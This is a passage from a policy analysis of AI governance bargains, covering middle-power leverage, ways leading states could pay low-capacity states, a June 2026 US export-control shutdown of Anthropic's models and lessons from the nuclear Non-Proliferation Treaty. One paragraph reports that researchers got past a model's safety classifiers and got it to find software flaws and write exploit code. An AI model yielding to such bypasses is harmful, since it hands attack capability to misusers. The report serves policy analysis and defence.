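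Foreign pressure can produce new laws more easily than competent investigations. Kenya's parliament could create a new offence within weeks, but investigators who can preserve digital evidence take years to train. A police force that resents a foreign demand can also respond slowly. American prosecutors who need evidence from a server in Nairobi therefore have a practical reason to help pay for the investigators who would collect it.

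This gives low-capacity states some bargaining power, provided they ask for help with the cost of enforcement and do not threaten to protect criminals. A government that made such a threat would invite sanctions and break the UN norm against knowingly allowing attacks from its territory. The best argument for low-capacity states is that they cannot carry out a duty without more staff. This can justify payment for police and equipment, but it is unlikely to persuade the United States to stop training a model.

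### Middle-power coalitions

States could gain more leverage by combining their assets, but their interests often conflict. Congo and Indonesia together mine well over four fifths of the world's cobalt. Yet Indonesia benefits when Congo alone restricts exports, so it has little reason to join a ban unless Congo shares the proceeds.

Middle powers hold assets that are much harder to replace than cobalt. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms produce more than 60% of memory chips. If these countries refused to supply American companies, frontier AI development would slow, but the suppliers would lose their best customers. South Korea also depends on the United States for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to retaliate.

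Twenty-two leaders backed the Finland–Norway call for control of frontier models when it launched on 21 September 2026, according to the Norwegian government. Besides testing and common standards, it suggests exploring a new international institution, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. These governments could strengthen their request for testing by refusing to buy models for public services unless the models have passed agreed tests. Developers would then have a commercial reason to cooperate even if their own governments did not require it. The purchases would have to be large enough to influence developers, and the governments would have to be willing to go without a good model that failed.

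Norway has an unusual opportunity because it also belongs to Pax Silica. In principle, it could ask for independent testing of models as a condition of providing the capital that Washington wants. It has little reason to do this alone, since American projects could look for money in the Gulf or Japan. Cooperation on cyber defence may be easier. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises show that middle powers are stronger together. Sharing warnings or tests also does not require any country to give up a supplier.

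Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that "technological swing states" gain leverage from their ties to both the United States and China. These middle powers have substantial technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on others. Tran argues that the opacity of AI models increases their leverage, because governments rely on certificates, audits and disclosure when nobody can fully explain how a model works. A state that both rivals trust could provide them.

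Tran finds that South Korea, Singapore and India use three different strategies. South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, while the United States is its main ally, so choosing either side would damage a relationship it depends on. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment, South Korea obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects, and uses its data centres, undersea cables and reputation for sound regulation to spread its standards. India tries to change what negotiations are about. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

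The evidence for leverage is mixed. South Korea's exemptions gave it time but did not change the American restrictions, and the Commerce Department revoked the exemptions in 2025 and later replaced them with annual approvals. India changed the language of international statements, which is easier than changing what a leading state builds. Tran chose three countries already known for balancing between the powers, and does not claim that their influence always came from a deliberate strategy.

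All three signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* places India's decision in the context of rivalry with China. Signing could mean the swing states are choosing a side, although Tran's theory allows for cooperation with one power on particular subjects. The theory would have stronger support if one of these states used its position to win a term that Washington or Beijing had initially refused, such as letting Singaporean inspectors check a US-China agreement.

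## What leading states can pay with, and whether the payment is reliable

A state that wins good terms still depends on the other side to deliver them. If the United States offers Kenya benefits for accepting an anti-misuse rule, Kenya will want benefits that are valuable and hard to take back, while the United States will want ones that criminals and rivals cannot misuse. Supporters and critics of package deals disagree partly over whether any benefit meets all three conditions.

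### Seven forms of payment

The table divides the resources, finished systems and money that Dennis and colleagues surveyed into seven forms. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Payment | Value to a low-capacity state | Misuse risk | Can the giver take it back? | Who owns it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High, because it can buy anything on sale | Low for AI, though officials may divert it | Only future instalments | The leading state's government |
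| Training | High if the trainees stay | Low | No | Universities, agencies and companies |
| Cloud compute | High for research and public services | Moderate, because the provider can watch for large training runs | At once | Cloud companies |
| Chips | High where there is power and staff | High, because owners can resell them or rent them out | Rarely, but it can refuse replacements | Chip companies |
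| Online access to a model | High, especially for restricted cyber models | Moderate, with monitoring | At once | The developer |
| Open model weights | Moderate, and falling as the model ages | High for capable cyber models | No | The developer, though anyone may keep a copy |
| Defensive cyber help | High where security staff are scarce | Low to moderate, because helpers learn a network's weaknesses | Only future help | Agencies and security companies |

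Money and training are safe to give and fairly permanent, but they cannot replace access to a restricted cyber model. Developers can offer such a model in safer and riskier versions, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted defenders. Fable 5 was for general use and came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like attacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still not reach anything dangerous. This makes Fable 5 safer to share, but less useful to a Kenyan engineer whose honest attempt to test a hospital's software resembles an attack.

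The restricted version also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later version, lists a price of $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A million dollars would buy 25 billion tokens, so the company's vetting is probably a bigger obstacle than its price. By default, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse, so a ministry that used the model to scan its own networks would leave a record of their weaknesses with a foreign company. Anthropic plans an alternative that would keep the data in the customer's systems.

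Chips in a Kenyan data centre would keep running after a quarrel with the supplier, at least until they broke or became obsolete, whereas a cloud provider can cut off compute by closing the account. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests that the least prepared countries start with cloud services and a little local compute, because this requires less investment at first. That makes financial sense, but it leaves the states with the least bargaining power relying on a benefit that providers can very easily withdraw.

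Software repairs are much harder to withdraw. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners in its programme for cyber defenders used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many of the partners that joined in June maintain software that other organizations around the world use. A Kenyan hospital can install the resulting patches without using the model, and no government can revoke them. But the patches also reach countries that have accepted no duties, so they are of little use as an offer in exchange for accepting duties. Help with installing them would work better, particularly since Anthropic finds that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

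### Promising what private companies own

A government can forbid a company to sell something more easily than it can force the company to sell it. The United States could use export law to keep Mythos out of Kenya. To guarantee Kenya access, it would need a new law or the agreement of Anthropic, which sets its own prices and security requirements. The government could also buy access in advance and give it away, much as governments bought vaccines for poorer countries, but it would still depend on a working relationship with Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports the company's view that the label was retaliation for its limits on military use.

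A company can't reliably promise access to its models without its government's support. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access within days because of a US government order. A treaty that promised model access would therefore have to bind both the developer and the government that regulates it.

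### The June 2026 shutdown

On 2 June, Anthropic extended its programme for defenders to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

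On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. According to News Times (2026), republishing a Bloomberg report, the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users, including Americans. The shutdown affected even the National Security Agency (NSA), which was using the latest version of Mythos. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

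The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They made the model identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models could find the flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could already get elsewhere.

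The order also surprised export lawyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. The order instead treated remote access to a model as an export. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict foreigners of every nationality. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

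On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Their foreign employees could use it too. Fable 5 remained blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

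The department withdrew its controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials expanded early access to important new models and a significant amount of compute for government testing.

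The export controls lasted 18 days, but their end did not by itself give every foreign defender access. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organizations and was still working with the government to extend it to other partners, including foreign ones.

### How allies responded

Anthropic has not published a list of countries with access to its Mythos model, so this account is incomplete. Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026) summarizes a press report that the June expansion would include NATO, the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of unnamed organizations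 in India also got access.

| Country or group | Before 12 June | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies and agencies, including the NSA | More than 100 institutions could regain Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| European Union | Anthropic offered access in early June | The EU was still seeking access on 1 July |
| NATO and Five Eyes partners | Reportedly included in the June expansion | Anthropic was still arranging foreign access to Mythos 5 on 30 June |
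| South Korea | Samsung and SK reportedly included | The government began work on its own cyber model |
| India | A few organizations had Mythos Preview | The order did not cover that older model |

Organizations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's vetting programmes. The product page does not list which countries qualify, so a Kenyan agency could not tell in advance whether its nationality would count against it.

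Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The European Commission was more conciliatory. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that it wanted more talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, but would not negotiate over EU legislation. The EU had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in late June, while the order was still in force, so membership evidently did not guarantee access to American models. An official from the United Arab Emirates, another member, asked that trusted partners help design such controls instead of having them imposed. At the G7, governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which might reassure its members but would exclude most developing countries.

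South Korea responded by trying to build a substitute. American officials had reportedly worried that a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos was too closely linked to China. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the country would train existing Korean models on security data to produce a specialized cyber model by the end of the year, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026). In September Jeon Eun-sook, a security executive at the technology company LG CNS, acknowledged that people asked why Korea did not simply use Mythos, and answered that repeated export controls limit how far Korea can rely on foreign models for national security (*해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*, 남, 2026).

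The ministry chose a consortium of 32 companies and institutions, led by Naver Cloud, to build the model. *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that it planned to lend them up to 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips over ten months. That is roughly 580 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the compute at Huawei's Horinger campus. The support also runs well past the original deadline. The government has set aside another 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a separate frontier programme that begins in March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that Korea needs both this programme and its existing national model project. The existing project aimed for 95% of the performance of leading models, and officials admit the target has become harder to reach.

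South Korea would still depend on American chips. But chips already installed would keep working after an order like the one in June, so relying on them is safer than relying on an online account. Kenya could not afford to copy the whole plan, though it could run an open model on far fewer chips.

The episode is limited evidence about treaties, because the United States had not promised access to Mythos to any government. A formal promise might have made Lutnick more cautious. Even so, nothing foreign users had done prompted the order, so they could not have avoided it by behaving well. The shutdown also hurt Americans, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle quickly. If developers learn to verify users' nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners and would meet less resistance in the United States.

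There is also a good argument for keeping access revocable. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock Mythos-level attacks, shutting down Fable 5 would have protected hospitals in Kenya as well as in the United States.

### What is on offer

The UN's 2025 report found that 59% of member states, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. In the weakest countries, electricity and internet connections are unreliable, few people have the necessary skills, and expected returns are often too low to attract private investors. These countries need grants more than opportunities to buy.

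In February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global AI fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable compute. Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) quotes him as saying that the $3 billion target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. It is also less than South Korea plans to spend on its frontier programme. At Epoch AI's estimated capital cost for Horinger, $3 billion would buy about 38,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of that campus. The money might buy more compute if spent on Nvidia's chips, but the fund would also have to pay for skills training and data.

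The $3 billion is a target for voluntary contributions, and an older UN fund suggests that such money is hard to raise. Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports total commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026. That is about 0.3% of the new target, though the comparison is rough because the older fund, which opened in 2023, has a broader, more administrative purpose. Its donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation, but not the United States or China. It is also trying to raise travel money for delegates from developing countries, an issue Zambia complained about when it abstained in November.

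Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so the proposed fund will soon lose its best-known advocate. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, participants suggested that governments, businesses and charities give countries a basic level of compute through shared regional pools. The summit also called for more investment, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no sum.

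The American AI exports programme, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is mainly a way to sell technology. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and federal agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees. The order did not specify an amount for recipients. If a loan is below the market rate, only the discount counts as a side-payment, and a country that cannot repay the loan gains little. American grants, such as the $50 million package for Panama under Pax Silica, have been much smaller than the sales Washington hopes for.

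Wealthy partners have received more substantial offers. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The buyers still had to pay for the chips and the electricity to run them, which both states could afford.

China has already given developing countries a great deal through open models, which they can download without waiting for a treaty or a fund. China cannot easily attach conditions to a free download, but it can attach them to training, hosting and technical support. In 2024 it promised ten AI training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, a useful but small programme. It also has the World AI Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026 with 29 signatories, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China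 Courts Developing Nations*.

### Export controls on both sides

American chip policy has changed almost as abruptly as policy on Mythos. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August the department was allowing the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. In November 2026 the department tightened its restrictions again, including those on compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Trump administration also adopted a policy of not enforcing the Biden administration's system of three country groups, according to Mayer Brown.

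These changes affect the value of chips that a country hosting data centres has already bought. A Kenyan operator might have to turn away Chinese customers, and lose the rent they pay, to keep its supply of American processors. A promise of chips is therefore worth more if the state making it also specifies which customers the operator may serve and how long those terms will last.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for exporters of open-source technology. The commerce ministry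 said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

The draft treats remote access more leniently than the American order did in June. That would help a Kenyan company that queries a Chinese model over the internet, but not a ministry that wants to run a restricted model on its own computers. The ministry's arrangement would be harder to revoke, but it might need a Chinese licence.

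### Making payments more reliable

The bargaining model can show how much unreliable access reduces the value of a deal. Suppose L accepts a duty that costs it 2 a year in return for access to an AI model worth 3 a year. If H cuts off access for a year with probability *x* and L still bears the full cost, L's expected gain is 3(1 − *x*) − 2, so the deal is worth accepting only if *x* is below 1/3. If L's hospitals depend on the AI model, losing it might also do damage worth 3. L's expected gain is then 1 − 6*x*, and the limit on *x* falls to 1/6.

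Delivering the benefits and duties in stages reduces L's wasted effort. If L can stop performing its duty one quarter after H cuts off access, it wastes 0.5 instead of 2 in a failed year. Without dependence on the model, L can now accept any *x* below 2/3. With dependence, the limit rises only from 1/6 to 2/9, because most of the loss comes from the damage to the hospitals. Staging also works poorly for duties that are hard to pause and restart. Kenya could pause chip inspections for a quarter, but it could not easily dismiss trained investigators and rehire them later.

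The UN's financing report proposes a version of staging in which a fund pays grants as recipients achieve agreed results. This protects donors more than recipients, who may have to spend money before they receive any. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* also describes bonds that would let a fund spend early against donors' future pledges. If a donor broke its promise, the bondholders would bear the loss and Kenya would already have its equipment. But investors would charge more for that risk. Bonds that pay for data centres also don't secure access to a restricted model.

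Escrow means that a neutral third party holds something valuable and releases it to the other side if one side breaks the agreement. In the example with dependent hospitals, L loses 6 if H cuts off the service, half in lost service and half in damage. A deposit of 6 would compensate L fully, but H would have to set aside twice the yearly value of the service. Someone would also have to decide whether H had broken its promise or responded to a real emergency, and money would not protect a hospital during an attack.

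The parties could instead put a copy of the model's weights in escrow. If the service stopped, Kenya would receive the model, though it would need enough compute to run it. But the copy would be a target for thieves, and releasing it would remove the safeguards that made online access acceptable. The copy would also have to be outside the United States before any dispute began, since an order like the one in June could forbid the transfer. The US government would be unlikely to license that export for a model with Mythos's cyber capabilities, though it might for an older or less dangerous one.

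A published rule would offer more modest protection. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could state which technical characteristics of a model trigger controls, so that all developers would know when to expect them. The department could also give, say, 60 days' notice to customers in countries that had kept their side of an agreement. An exception for emergencies would be hard to avoid, though, and Lutnick presumably thought he faced an emergency in June.

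Regional pools like those proposed in Barbados would give recipients joint ownership of chips. The US government could not switch off ordinary chips in a Kenyan or Barbadian data centre, but it can order a cloud provider to cut off service within hours. Members would still need licences to replace the chips every few years, and they would have to agree on who could use them during a shortage. Pooling works less well for restricted models, because the developer still owns the model and can stop updating it.

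A second supplier reduces the harm from a sudden cut-off. Suppose L spends 0.5 a year to keep a substitute ready, and the substitute prevents the damage to its hospitals but is worth 2 instead of 3. L then expects to gain 0.5 − *x* a year, so it can accept any *x* below 1/2, three times the limit without a substitute. However, L gains less in years without a cut-off.

Having two suppliers protects a country only if the same decision can't cut off both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available when Anthropic's two models became unavailable, so a second American company would have helped in June. But by the end of the month the American government was also deciding who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A Chinese open model would be a more independent substitute, but American officials' concern about the South Korean telecommunications company suggests that a country with close ties to China could lose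 the American access it was trying to protect.

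## What the nuclear bargain shows

Supporters of an AI package deal often cite the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which also offered countries a technology that suppliers could withhold. Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks from the countries that kept their weapons. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

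### The exchange, article by article

Under the treaty, only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Non-nuclear states | Not make or acquire nuclear weapons | International inspectors |
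| III | Non-nuclear states | Let inspectors account for all their nuclear material | International inspectors, who can report a violation to the UN Security Council |
| IV | All members, but mainly those with the technology | Help others to use nuclear energy peacefully | Nobody, since the article sets no amount |
| VI | All members, but mainly the five nuclear states | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | Nobody, since the article sets no deadline |

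The duties of the non-nuclear states are much easier to check than what they get in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can measure a country's uranium and notice if some is missing, but it can't measure whether Russia is negotiating disarmament in good faith. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right", so a developing country can argue that access was never given in exchange for its duties.

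Under Article X, a member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A member could therefore acquire civilian technology, then leave and use it for weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No other member had left by the time of the 2026 Review Conference. The count of 191 members still includes North Korea, because the other members have never settled its status. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons.

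Nine states have nuclear weapons, although more than 30 have explored the option at some time. Many diplomats in the 1960s expected the weapons to spread much further. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the bargain.

### Did civilian help buy restraint?

Membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence that offering civilian nuclear help persuaded countries to forgo weapons, because most members were never likely to build a bomb. Fiji, for example, could not have built one, and it benefited when larger countries made the same promise. Better tests are whether suppliers rewarded countries for accepting restraint, and whether the help made those countries less likely to seek weapons.

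Suppliers seem to have had other priorities. Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that they used civilian nuclear cooperation to strengthen their allies and to help the enemies of their enemies. Countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive technology, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to. The United States' 2005 agreement with India fits this pattern. India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the NPT, but the United States agreed to sell it nuclear fuel and reactor parts, partly to counter China's growing power.

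The help may also have made weapons programmes more likely. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Help can have this effect because a government may divert equipment to military use, or its scientists may learn skills that a weapons programme needs. The risk was higher even when suppliers only trained scientists or provided research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

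Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied help from the IAEA itself, whose technical cooperation programme gives equipment, training and advice, mainly to developing countries. They found that this help seemed to make nuclear weapons more likely. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), who edited the journal issue that published the study, considered the result strongly counterintuitive because the IAEA also inspects nuclear sites.

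Brown and Kaplow collected every national project from 1972 to 2010 and compared those up to 2000 with the dates of known weapons programmes. For each country in each year, they counted projects on the *fuel cycle*, such as uranium mining, fuel manufacture and reactor design, and tested whether a higher number predicted an active weapons programme the following year. They accounted for military disputes, nuclear-armed rivals, alliances, trade, NPT membership and the country's general interest in nuclear technology.

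The average country had 0.7 fuel-cycle projects. Raising that number to 4.1, two standard deviations above the average, increased an otherwise average country's predicted probability of having a weapons programme in a given year from 0.14% to 0.75%. That is more than five times as high but still small. For a country like Iran in 2000, which already had strong reasons to want a bomb, the same increase in projects raised the probability by 12 percentage points.

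Cause and effect could run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help finding uranium. Brown and Kaplow therefore examined starting a weapons programme separately from continuing one. Fuel-cycle projects predicted the start of a programme even three years ahead, though only at the 10% significance level. They did not predict continuation that far ahead. This is some evidence that the help encouraged governments to start, but few countries started programmes in those years, so a handful of cases could change the result.

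Unlike Fuhrmann, Brown and Kaplow found that agreements between pairs of countries no longer predicted weapons programmes once they took IAEA projects into account. This may be because their analysis begins in 1972, while Fuhrmann's includes the 1950s and 1960s, when suppliers were less cautious. Nicholas Miller is more sceptical that civilian nuclear programmes lead to weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, he argues that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

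None of this proves that the exchange failed as a whole. A country that received a lot of help might have been more dangerous without it, if it had also stayed outside the treaty and avoided inspections. Brown and Kaplow found that joining the NPT had no significant effect on weapons programmes, but they caution that governments choose whether to join. The treaty would look more effective than it was if the countries that joined had little interest in weapons anyway, and less effective if some joined because the United States was worried about them.

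Some narrower deals did exchange technology for a specific restraint. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes American cooperation agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan under which both gave up making nuclear fuel, the step that can bring a country closest to a bomb. Both could buy fuel abroad, which limited what they gave up. Still, these agreements resemble a package deal more closely than Article IV does, because the United States made its help depend on a promise it could check.

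### Collusion, pressure and protection

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons by combining two older views of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. One view is that the treaty was a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up weapons in return for benefits. The other is that it was a cartel, in which the United States and the Soviet Union forced everyone else to accept their monopoly. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers did secretly cooperate to coerce unwilling states, but that this was feasible only because most states complied willingly.

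Some invented numbers show why each part depends on the other. Suppose there are 100 non-nuclear states. Stopping the spread of weapons is worth 20 a year to the two superpowers together, and coercing one unwilling state costs them 1. Enforcement is worthwhile if 10 states are unwilling, but if 40 are, it costs 40 and the superpowers would do better to let weapons spread. Yet if the superpowers did not coerce the 10 in the first case, some of the other 90 would reconsider, because they gave up weapons on the understanding that their neighbours would too.

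The superpowers also had to act together. If the United States restrained its allies while the Soviet Union armed its own, the United States would bear the burden of enforcement and lose ground to its rival. Until well into the 1960s, both saw advantages in letting some allies acquire nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers changed their minds because France and China became much less obedient allies after getting the bomb.

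The historian Leopoldo Nuti questions this account of the superpowers' motives in the most critical of four reviews of the article, which Maddux (2017) introduces in *Article Review Forum 68*. He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could by then destroy the other. He also points out that they enforced the rules selectively. The Soviet Union had wanted India to sign the NPT in the late 1960s, when a refusal by India might have encouraged West Germany to refuse too. It did not criticize India's 1974 nuclear test, because West Germany had signed by then and a nuclear India could help balance China. The United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

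Such exceptions weaken the claim that the superpowers consistently put non-proliferation first, but there is still plenty of evidence that pressure worked elsewhere. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that the United States helped keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow by persuading and coercing both allies and adversaries, but that this policy is becoming less effective.

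Another explanation is that allies who trust the United States to defend them have less need of their own bomb. Gartzke and Kroenig report that a study by Bleek and Lorber supports this. Brown and Kaplow's figures are weak evidence against it, since countries with a nuclear-armed ally were slightly more likely to have a weapons programme. However, Brown and Kaplow suspect that their measure of protection was poor. Alliances are also most common among countries in danger, which have more reason to want weapons.

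The United States often combined pressure with protection. In the 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. Washington warned that the purchase would put the two countries' security relationship at risk. South Korea, which had ratified the NPT in 1975, cancelled the purchase in 1976. Access to civilian reactors was also at stake, so the effect of any one inducement can't be isolated. But the case suggests that the most valuable inducement the United States offered was protection, which is not part of the treaty.

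A country that relies on another state's protection faces the same commitment problem as one that relies on restricted AI models. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. This promise was weaker than an American defence treaty, but governments considering irreversible concessions will probably remember what happened to Ukraine.

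Access to civilian technology seems to have been a minor reason for nuclear restraint. Mutual restraint among neighbours probably mattered more to countries with little interest in weapons, while pressure and protection probably mattered more to those that could have built them. Civilian help may still have made the treaty easier for governments to defend at home.

### The promise to disarm

The nuclear states have met their disarmament commitment under Article VI unevenly. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when governments signed the treaty in 1968. The total rose to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000. The United States and Russia made nearly all of those cuts, mostly because the Cold War ended. According to a January 2026 brief by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, the agreements limiting existing arsenals have ended and no replacements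 are in sight.

Non-nuclear states have little means of enforcing the promise, and in 1995 they gave up much of the leverage they had. The treaty's original term was 25 years, so the nuclear states needed the other members' consent to extend it. The members agreed to extend it indefinitely, and in return the non-nuclear states got political commitments, including commitments to complete a ban on nuclear tests and to work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. A low-capacity state negotiating over AI would have good reason to insist on an expiry date, even though a short-lived treaty is harder to enforce.

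Members review the NPT about every five years and try to agree on a joint document. They failed in 2015 because the United States rejected a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 because Russia objected to language about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, also failed. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed, though he thinks the members came remarkably close to agreement.

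*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle to agreement was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-inspected nuclear sites. Many other states wanted the text to address the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, revised the draft four times and then withdrew it without a vote. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews.

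Before the talks failed, the final draft already had weaker language on the nuclear states' disarmament obligations than earlier versions, according to Inter Press Service (2026). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear states for the lack of meaningful new steps.

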